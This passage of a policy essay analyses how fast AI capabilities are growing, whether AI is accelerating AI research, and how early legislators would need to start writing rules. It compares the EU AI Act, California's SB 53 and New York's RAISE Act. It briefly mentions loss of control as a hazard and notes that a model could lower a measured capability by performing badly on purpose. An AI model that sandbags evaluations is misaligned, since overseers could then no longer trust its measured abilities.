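Here L is the factor by which AI has multiplied research labour, E is the corresponding factor for experimental compute, and a is the weight of labour. If experiments get no extra compute, E is 1. If labour and compute also matter equally, a is one half, and L has to be the square of m. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

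Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so maintaining the doubled pace takes more and more labour. After several months, Cotra guesses that the multiplier is now about ten. This means each researcher gets ten days of work done in every calendar day, as if thinking, reading and talking all went ten times faster. It differs from giving each researcher nine new colleagues, who would get in each other's way.

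The equal weighting of labour and compute has a very large effect on the result:

| Speed-up in software progress | Labour needed if its weight is 0.7 | If its weight is 0.5 | If its weight is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 2.5 times | 3.7 times | 6.3 times | 21 times |
| 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |

The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. Suppose instead that the two are hard to substitute, so that software progress follows their harmonic mean:

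m = 2L/(L + 1)

Ten times the labour would then speed up software progress by 1.8 times, and no amount of labour could double it.

The calculation is equally sensitive to the initial estimate of the speed-up. METR's estimate was 1.4 with all developers included. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the speed-up due to AI is 1.32. If software also supplies half of normal progress, m is 1.64, and the labour required under Cotra's formula is only 2.7 times the original amount, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

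Cotra finds some support for a figure of ten in reports from Anthropic's employees. In informal Slack polls in October, staff voted with emoji and reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Such self-reports can also be badly wrong. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Output figures are little more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

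Well-informed outsiders had expected far less. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ten is a possible value, but it is calculated from METR's headline estimate using a convenient formula, and nobody has measured it.

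### Where the loop could stall

Even if Cotra is right about the present, the feedback loop could still die out. If each gain in capability leads to another 70% as large, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to about 3.3 times the first one. If each leads to another 120% as large, the gains keep growing.

Davidson splits the loop into three stages and asks how METR's assessment should change one's view of each, with the amount of compute held fixed.

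In the first stage, better models supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index seems to have brought a large rise in labour.

In the second, extra labour has to increase the total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, such as the harmonic-mean formula. This argument holds only if the speed-up was about twofold and AI caused most of it. For a speed-up of 1.32 times, the formula requires 4.6 times the labour, which is possible.

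Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck somewhat later. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Money may also limit acceleration. dprkay calculates that daily spending on AI by OpenAI's heaviest users doubled in about five weeks last summer, to $7,500 a researcher, and expects room for only a few more doublings.

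The third stage turns research effort into better models, and diminishing returns could stop the loop here. If each improvement takes twice as much effort as the last, doubling effort only keeps progress steady. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than before because some recent progress came unusually easily from reinforcement learning.

Davidson adds that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must raise their estimate of how much AI labour contributes, how well research effort pays off, or both. But the speed-up could instead have come from a one-time gain, such as a larger model or the first big expansion of reinforcement learning. In that case, progress was easier for a while, which is weak evidence about the returns to research next year.

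Davidson considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Even if it does not, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its mind most sharply. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* only slightly earlier dates than before. They had also begun to move away from METR's time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon would amount to fully automated coding.

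METR's assessment then led them to estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by 1.7 times. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. By this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term refers to AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

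They reached that date in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that employees report | Mid-2028 |

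The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first method takes METR's estimate as an input and the last two rely on Anthropic's own data or on its employees' impressions. An error in METR's reading of Anthropic would therefore weaken much of the case. The February date also moves later if AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May, and the forecasters call their attempt to explain August's miss highly preliminary.

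The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view, partly by reasoning from AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to verify, such as mathematics, to what it will soon do in AI research (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. His argument depends on how much of AI research can be checked as cleanly as a proof, and models' weak results on open-ended tasks suggest that an important part of it can't be checked that way.

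Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a debate published as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil traces the disagreement to the strength of the loop. For software alone to drive an explosion, AI would have to keep finding ways to use fixed compute and roughly fixed data more efficiently, through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20% chance of this in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. He expects that once AI has automated research, faster progress will quickly remove the remaining weaknesses of current models, such as their need for so much data.

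They disagree less than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest, because the dates refer to different events. Automating AI research is a much narrower achievement than full automation, and Erdil's median leaves a substantial chance of something much sooner. The two agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely.

Evidence by the end of 2027 should make it easier to judge between their views. If Kokotajlo is right, the doubling time of METR's time horizon should fall well below 3.6 months during the year, provided METR has tasks long enough to measure it. If a shortage of compute or diminishing returns slow the feedback loop, the doubling time could stay the same or lengthen, even if AI does most of the work in the laboratories.

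## How early would rule-making have to start?

If a rule must be in force on the day models reach a threshold, legislators have to begin one policy lag earlier. Call the threshold T, the lag L and the doubling time D. Capability doubles L/D times during the lag, so work must begin when it stands at

S = T × 2^(−L/D)

Suppose rules must be in place by the time the best model reaches 200 hours on METR's 50% horizon, a threshold chosen only for illustration, and that putting them in place takes 24 months. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first found, it doubles 3.4 times in that period, so work must begin when the best model reaches 19 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 6.7 times, and work must begin at two hours.

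An official who knows today's horizon, h, can also work out a date. The horizon reaches T after D × log₂(T/h), so the latest start is

today + D × log₂(T/h) − L

The dates below count from a horizon of 40 hours on 20 November 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon at which work must begin (200-hour threshold) | Latest start for 200 hours | Latest start for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 19 hours | End of March 2026 | March 2028 |
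| 4.9 months | 7 hours | Start of November 2025 | March 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 2 hours | End of July 2025 | End of July 2026 |
| 2.1 months | 4 minutes | Mid-April 2025 | November 2025 |

The starting horizons differ by a factor of more than 250, but the dates for reaching 200 hours all fall within a year of each other. The horizons vary more because each is calculated using a constant doubling time for the whole 24 months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with a horizon of two hours, whereas if the horizon had been doubling every 2.1 months, the best model that month would have managed only four-minute tasks.

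Every start date for the 200-hour threshold has already passed, so the doubling time affects only how late a law that takes two years to make would be. For the 2,000-hour threshold, the start dates span 28 months and two are still to come, so the doubling time matters much more.

Faster growth strengthens the case for acting early, but it also makes it harder to tell when to start. Because the doubling time, D, is in the exponent, overestimating it by 10% raises the calculated starting horizon by about a quarter if the true doubling time is seven months, and by about half if it is 3.6 months. Faster growth also moves the starting point down to task lengths where models look weak and the scale is least informative. A starting point of four minutes is in the range where, according to Fithian, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI.

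An official planning an AI law in July 2025 could easily have decided to start too late. The best model had a horizon of roughly two hours, and METR's published doubling time was seven months. At that rate, models would reach 200 hours in mid-2029, so work on a law that takes two years to make could wait until the summer of 2027. But if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach 200 hours that same summer, and the official will have started two years late despite using the best-known estimate correctly.

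Making rules faster helps as much as slowing the technology would. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, work on a law that takes 12 months instead of 24 can start when the horizon reaches 20 hours instead of two.

### How long laws have taken

The table measures the time from the first formal proposal to the day the rules apply. It leaves out the time legislators needed to decide they wanted a law, so the full delay is longer.

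| Rule | Proposed | Applies from | Lag in months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 7.3 | 14.3 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 11.3 | 22.1 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 | 12.5 | 24.3 |
| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
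| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

The last column overstates the EU's lag in doublings, since horizons grew more slowly before 2024. It is about right for the American states. Among the models METR has measured, the longest horizon rose from 3.6 minutes when California's legislature took up SB 1047 to 320 minutes when SB 53 took effect, which is 6.5 doublings.

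The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Most duties did not apply at that point. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 and are enforced from August 2026.

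The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Member states added some to their own draft in December 2022, and the lag is 32 months if counted from then, instead of 51. Adding a new subject to a bill already in progress can be faster than starting a new bill.

The high-risk rules, which cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, they were postponed because the technical standards and other support that companies needed to apply them were not ready. The extra 16 months for stand-alone systems amount to 4.4 doublings at METR's latest pace. But these rules concern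 everyday uses of AI more than the irreversible harms for which the argument for acting early is strongest.

The same amending law shows that the EU can move faster. While negotiating it, the Council and Parliament added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than 13 months after the Commission proposed the law. Lawmakers had an existing law to amend, and few people were willing to defend the practice.

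California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or very costly damage, including through attacks on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a transparency law. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) calls the year of negotiations before the signing tumultuous. Counted on its own, SB 53 took 12 months to go from bill to effect. To get this shorter lag, the state gave up the power to stop a release.

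California's SB 53 also provides for revision. A state department must recommend updates every year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). At the latest pace, 3.3 doublings occur between sets of recommendations, and the legislature still has to act on them.

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025 and passed it in June, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that needed a second law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The best model had a horizon of about an hour when the bill was introduced and about 40 hours by November 2026, so the horizon doubled more than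 five times between the bill's introduction and the date the law takes effect.

Congress's lag can't be measured yet because it has passed no comprehensive law on frontier models. But Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September.

### Does any time horizon mark a danger?

The formula needs a threshold, and nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 200 hours or at any other horizon. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so one model could be far past a dangerous level in one field and far short of it in another.

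The choice of success rate matters as much as the choice of hours. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that for some abilities, any success at all is transformative and a higher success rate adds little. An attacker who can try hundreds of times may need only a 1% success rate. With the slope METR found for GPT-5, a model reaches 1% success on tasks of a given length 8.2 doublings before it reaches 50%, or about two and a half years at the latest pace. Under Hamilton's rule, the gap is 4.6 doublings, or 16 months. Neither curve is reliable so far from the data, and repeated attempts help less when a model fails the same task every time. Still, a regulator who chose 50% out of habit could start more than a year too late for this kind of danger.

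Specific hazards differ in how closely they follow the horizon:

- **Hacking** has its own doubling times. For a two-year law, the UK AI Security Institute's first estimate, eight months, means starting at an eighth of the dangerous level, and its later one, 4.7 months, at about a thirty-fourth.
- **Biological weapons** also require materials, equipment and skill at a laboratory bench, none of which a software task tests. There is no doubling time for this danger, so the formula cannot give a starting point. Amodei adds that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.
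- **Loss of control and automated AI research** come closest to what METR measures, since both depend on a model carrying out long technical projects by itself. METR gives priority to measuring models when someone will use the result to judge risks of this kind.

A general time horizon is therefore most useful as a reason to examine particular abilities more closely. A law that used it to define danger would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

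### Why laws count computing power instead

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than on ability. In the EU, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can rebut the presumption. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

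Compute has practical advantages over a time horizon. A developer knows how much compute a model will use before training begins, but testers can measure a horizon only once the model exists. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, skips some releases, and for half of 2026 had too few hard tasks to measure the best models. Compute also doesn't depend on how testers score cheating, and a model cannot lower it by performing badly on purpose.

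But compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large and expensive ones the bill covered. Compute also becomes a less reliable measure each year as algorithms improve. In Cotra's example, efficiency triples annually, so after two years a developer needs only a ninth of the compute for the same ability. If a law took two years from drafting to taking effect, a legislature that had set a threshold of 10²⁶ to catch a certain ability would have to lower it to about 10²⁵. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, which shortens the lag for the threshold only.

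New York has moved further from measuring danger. The first version of its law used compute and training cost to decide which companies were large developers, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the compute test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A revenue test identifies companies that can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure what their models can do. A small, well-funded laboratory could train a dangerous model before it had sold anything.

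The proposal Anthropic published with Amodei's essay uses compute only to decide which models need testing. An outside tester would then examine each model for four hazards: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only because of those hazards. This is better than treating compute as a measure of risk, because a threshold set too low would lead to some unnecessary tests but wouldn't ban any models. The tests would still have to detect the hazards, and it is far from certain that they could do so for biological weapons and loss of control.

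### The test case: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview. METR had estimated the time horizon of the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 was 61 days old, so METR's 131-day doubling time pointed to a time horizon of about 17 hours for Mythos Preview.

Others tried to estimate the horizon from the model's benchmark scores before METR had tested it:

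- Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted a line through the overall capability scores and METR horizons of 14 reasoning models. The fit was very close, and it gave 16 hours.
- *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the model's jump on the capabilities index into 2.86 doublings, which gave 87 hours.
- A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* calculated that another reader's conversion of the model's score on SWE-bench Verified implied a 5.7-fold jump, or 68 hours. The reader had never published the method, because nobody knew at what score that benchmark stops being informative.

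The lowest and highest estimates are 2.4 doublings apart, or almost nine months of progress at METR's latest pace. METR could not determine which estimate was right because its task suite gave no reliable figures above 16 hours. The best public models had a horizon of only about 40 hours on a different suite in November, so the estimate of 87 hours in April was probably much too high.

The trend thus predicted reasonably well how capable the next model would be in general, but not that this model would be the one to alarm banks and governments. Mythos Preview was surprisingly good at hacking, doing far better than the UK institute's own cyber trend had implied. In 2023, Anthropic was worried about biological weapons and autonomous misbehaviour, and did not guess that hacking would come first.

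Legislators also lose 3.6 months of lead time if a jump of this kind puts a model one doubling above the trend. To allow for that, they would have to start when models reach half the horizon the formula gives. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that we should expect a step up in model size to break the trend. Developers know in advance when they are training a much larger model, so requiring them to tell the government could give some warning of the next jump.

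Governments reacted quickly by their own standards. On 4 June, 58 days after the system card, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft called for twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Work on a text of that length probably began before April. By then the Trump administration had issued an order that Amodei welcomed as a small step towards a greater role for government. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. Eight months after the system card, or 2.2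 doublings at the latest pace, Congress had not passed the Obernolte-Trahan draft, the FRONTIER Act or the Senate's September draft.

When Mythos Preview appeared, the laws already in force could do little. California's SB 53 had applied for three months but dealt only with transparency. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another four months.

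If a law takes two years to pass and put into force, legislators would have had to start in April 2024 to have it in force by April 2026. In April 2024, the best models had time horizons of four or five minutes. California's legislature was working on such a law that month, SB 1047, which was meant to prevent harms including attacks on critical infrastructure. It would have taken effect well before Mythos Preview. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

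## What speaks against early rules, and which rules can be made early?

When California's legislators drafted SB 1047, about two years before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, they had to guess what a dangerous model would look like and how to test one. Many objections to early rules are based on how badly such guesses tend to turn out.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave this problem its classic form. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, society and the economy have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, though most people now call it the Collingridge dilemma. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes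 the later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

The exponential argument addresses only one side of the dilemma. It gives a reason to think that the time for easy control will end sooner than it seems, but it doesn't help predict what the harms will be. Faster growth makes the harms harder to predict, because legislators have to begin work when models are further below the dangerous level. A shorter doubling time is therefore a reason to start earlier, but it also makes a worse law more likely.

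Control over AI can also end suddenly, a possibility that Collingridge does not stress. People take years to build habits and businesses around a product, but a company can lose control of a model in a day if thieves copy its weights or the company publishes them.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse, correct and adapt rather than relying on better prediction. He thought mature technologies become inflexible because of entrenched interests, competition, long lead times and scale. His recommendation also applies to laws, since a statute can become as entrenched as a technology.

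### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic's trouble with rigid lists in its own safety policy is good evidence for it, since the company knew its models better than any legislature could and wanted the policy to work. Amodei says this is why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) adds two examples from legislation. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Less than a year after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run of R1's base model had apparently cost under $6 million. California would have needed a new bill to lower the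 limit.

The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks, because missing R1 would have mattered only if R1 could cause the kind of mass harm the bill was about, and Winter and Bullock do not show that it could. Mythos Preview, the model that did alarm governments, came from a leading company and was larger than its predecessors, so it would almost certainly have passed the limit. The limit in SB 1047 is now out of date, but the harm the bill addressed is still a concern.

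Early rules could partly meet this objection by specifying the harms to prevent and leaving the methods open. Under what lawyers call management-based regulation, a company must take measures against a stated risk but chooses the measures itself. The drawback is that a company cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough, and a regulator or court has to decide afterwards.

Definitions go out of date too. Winter and Bullock point out that the EU's AI Act regulates models, so it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and must meet all the duties that come with it. A regulator can update many details of the Act, but it cannot change the decision to regulate models.

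### If society adopts AI slowly

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor raised another objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Methods can improve very fast, but people and organisations change slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

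Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory productivity rose little for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign whole factories around production lines. In medicine, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey is too old to show how much people use AI now, though the historical argument does not depend on it.

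If harm comes from the use of AI, and that use spreads over decades, then METR's doubling time is the wrong measure of how soon rules are needed. Legislators could watch the effects appear in one industry after another and respond to each, as American regulators did with new curbs on automated trading after the "flash crash" of 2010.

This objection is strong for job losses or unfair hiring software. It fails for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The two authors accepted this in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. Slow adoption can even make attacks worse, because it slows the defenders. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, while a small hospital has to find the money, choose a product and install it.

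On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the balance between attack and defence. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at superhuman scale. These tools came to be used mainly for defence because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI may upset this balance for a time and put schools, hospitals and power grids in real danger.

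Their latest statements leave little disagreement about the speed of progress. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want early warning of recursive self-improvement, though expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in their first tests.

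The remaining dispute is about what governments should do early. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose heavy restrictions on what companies may release, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. If they are right, blocking a dangerous model keeps its abilities from attackers for perhaps one or two doubling times. A law that took two years to pass would achieve little with that delay unless defenders used it to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that testing before release could give defenders such time.

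### Who gains from the rules

Critics also accuse the companies that ask for regulation of wanting protection from competitors. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* reports that the top comment in one online discussion of Amodei's essay made this charge. Others pointed to the timing of Anthropic's legislative proposal, which it published in June 2026. The company had filed to sell shares to the public by 1 June, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards* (2026).

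The objection is stronger when it leaves out motives. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies, so it burdens small ones more. Legislators who write rules early also have only existing companies' practices to copy. The American record fits this. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. The laws in California and New York mostly require leading developers to publish documents they were already publishing voluntarily.

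Concentration can also be a safety problem. If many products rely on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Legislators can answer part of this by exempting small developers. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposes to cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Only big companies exceed those limits, which addresses the Context's objection that most publishers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could not bear the cost. But a laboratory that spent $900 million a year and sold nothing would also be exempt from every duty, however dangerous its model.

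An agency can order a company to restrict a model that runs on the company's servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. An evaluator would therefore have to judge an open model more strictly than a closed one with the same abilities, which would favour companies that sell only closed models, such as Anthropic.

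None of this shows that the argument for early rules is wrong. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI all found fast growth, and none of them sells frontier models. The charge of self-interest is stronger where a company controls the evidence, as with the heavily redacted data on AI research inside Anthropic. Commercial interest also doesn't predict which rules a company will ask for. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's, and the evaluator in OpenAI's version cannot block a release.

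### Rivals abroad

President Trump's administration argued in 2026 that restraint at home would help rival countries. Winter and Bullock, who favour some regulation, take seriously a version of this argument in which authoritarian states will almost certainly continue their AI research if democracies restrict theirs, so the restriction may not reduce the long-term danger at all. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

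How much a rule reduces a country's lead over a rival depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose the country is six months ahead and both double their models' time horizons every 3.6 months. If the country requires a month of testing before each release, and research continues during the tests, every model comes out a month late. The country's lead in released models falls from six months to five and shrinks no further.

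A rule that slows research does more damage, because the loss accumulates:

time until the lead is gone = lead / share of growth lost

If the rule cuts the rate of growth by 10%, a six-month lead lasts five years. If it halves the rate, the lead lasts one year. (This assumes that the rival does not depend on copying the leader. If it does, it slows down as well.)

The objection therefore applies strongly to a long halt by one country but only weakly to disclosure or testing. Some rules would even protect the lead. A rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once, and Anthropic's proposal would require developers to secure their weights against foreign states and their own staff. Amodei uses the rivalry with China mainly to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, and he wants democracies to coordinate their safety rules so that none of them loses by adopting them.

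### Does acting late cost more than acting early?

Proponents usually reply that acting too late costs more than acting too early. A simple model shows when that is true:

expected cost of acting early = C + p(1 − a)H

expected cost of waiting = p(1 − b)H

- p is the probability that the danger is real and arrives in the period considered.
- H is the harm it does if there is no rule.
- a is the share of that harm an early rule prevents.
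- b is the share that a law passed later, after clear warning, would still prevent.
- C is the cost of the early rule, including lost innovation.

Acting early is cheaper if p(a − b)H is greater than C. The model leaves out the cost of the later law, which society pays only if the danger appears.

As an illustration, let the harm be 100 units and its probability 10%. The early rule prevents half the harm and costs one unit a year, and legislators repeal it after three years. A later law would come too late to prevent anything. Acting early then costs 3 + 5 = 8, and waiting costs 10. Changing the assumptions gives:

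| Assumptions | Acting early | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 10 |
| The early rule misses its target and prevents only a tenth of the harm | 12 | 10 |
| The probability of the danger is 2% | 4 | 2 |
| A later law would still prevent 40% of the harm | 8 | 6 |
| Nobody manages to repeal the early rule for 20 years | 25 | 10 |
| The same, but the probability of the danger is 50% | 45 | 50 |

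The doubling time affects b because fast growth leaves less time between the first clear warning and the harm, so a later law prevents less. But waiting can be the better choice even if b is not large. Suppose legislators would know more later and could write a much better aimed law, which would prevent 80% of the harm if it came in time. With the other numbers as in the first row, that law would need only a one-in-four chance of coming in time to match the early rule.

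Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, and note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Slow legislatures are the main reason to start early, but also the main reason to fear that an early mistake will last. Their most serious example is nuclear power. They think regulators made it so expensive that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear energy would have prevented.

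Governments do loosen rules, sometimes quickly. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems within nine months of the Commission proposing the delay, and courts and the executive eventually undid the American restrictions on encryption software. In both cases an industry had strong reasons to push for the change. A rule that burdened only small companies or volunteers might last much longer.

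Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because nobody has a sound basis for estimating p. An insurer can count past car accidents, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that a legislator cannot decide what to do from the table. It can still help identify what two people disagree about, since one may doubt the danger while the other doubts that anyone will repeal the rule.

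Some proponents avoid the problem by assuming an enormous H. If the harm is human extinction, even a tiny p seems to justify almost any C. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the possible benefits are as hard to bound as the risks. If a rule blocked those benefits, C would be enormous too, and the comparison would not show whether the rule was justified.

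Legislators can do better by looking for rules that work well under most of the assumptions. Such a rule has to cost little, be easy to undo, or take effect only once the danger appears.

| Design | What it needs from capability measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Almost nothing, and they produce new data | Companies choose the tests and what to redact |
| State capacity to test models | Nothing at the start | Takes years to build and gives no power to act |
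| Duties triggered by measured capability | A reliable test and an agreed trigger | False alarms and missed dangers |
| Expiry dates | A fresh assessment before each renewal | A useful rule may lapse |
| Power to block releases | A judgement of risk, unless the ground is a failure to test | Governments may abuse it |

### Disclosure and state capacity: "Radical Optionality"

Winter and Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Their strategy is to avoid heavy rules for now while governments build the ability to regulate well later. It rests on four assumptions:

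1. AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution may well arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks it will bring.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The list includes no doubling time, so the argument would still hold if METR's trend slowed sharply, as long as transformative AI within a decade remained a real possibility. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of being useless, but they consider any significant burden on innovation a serious drawback.

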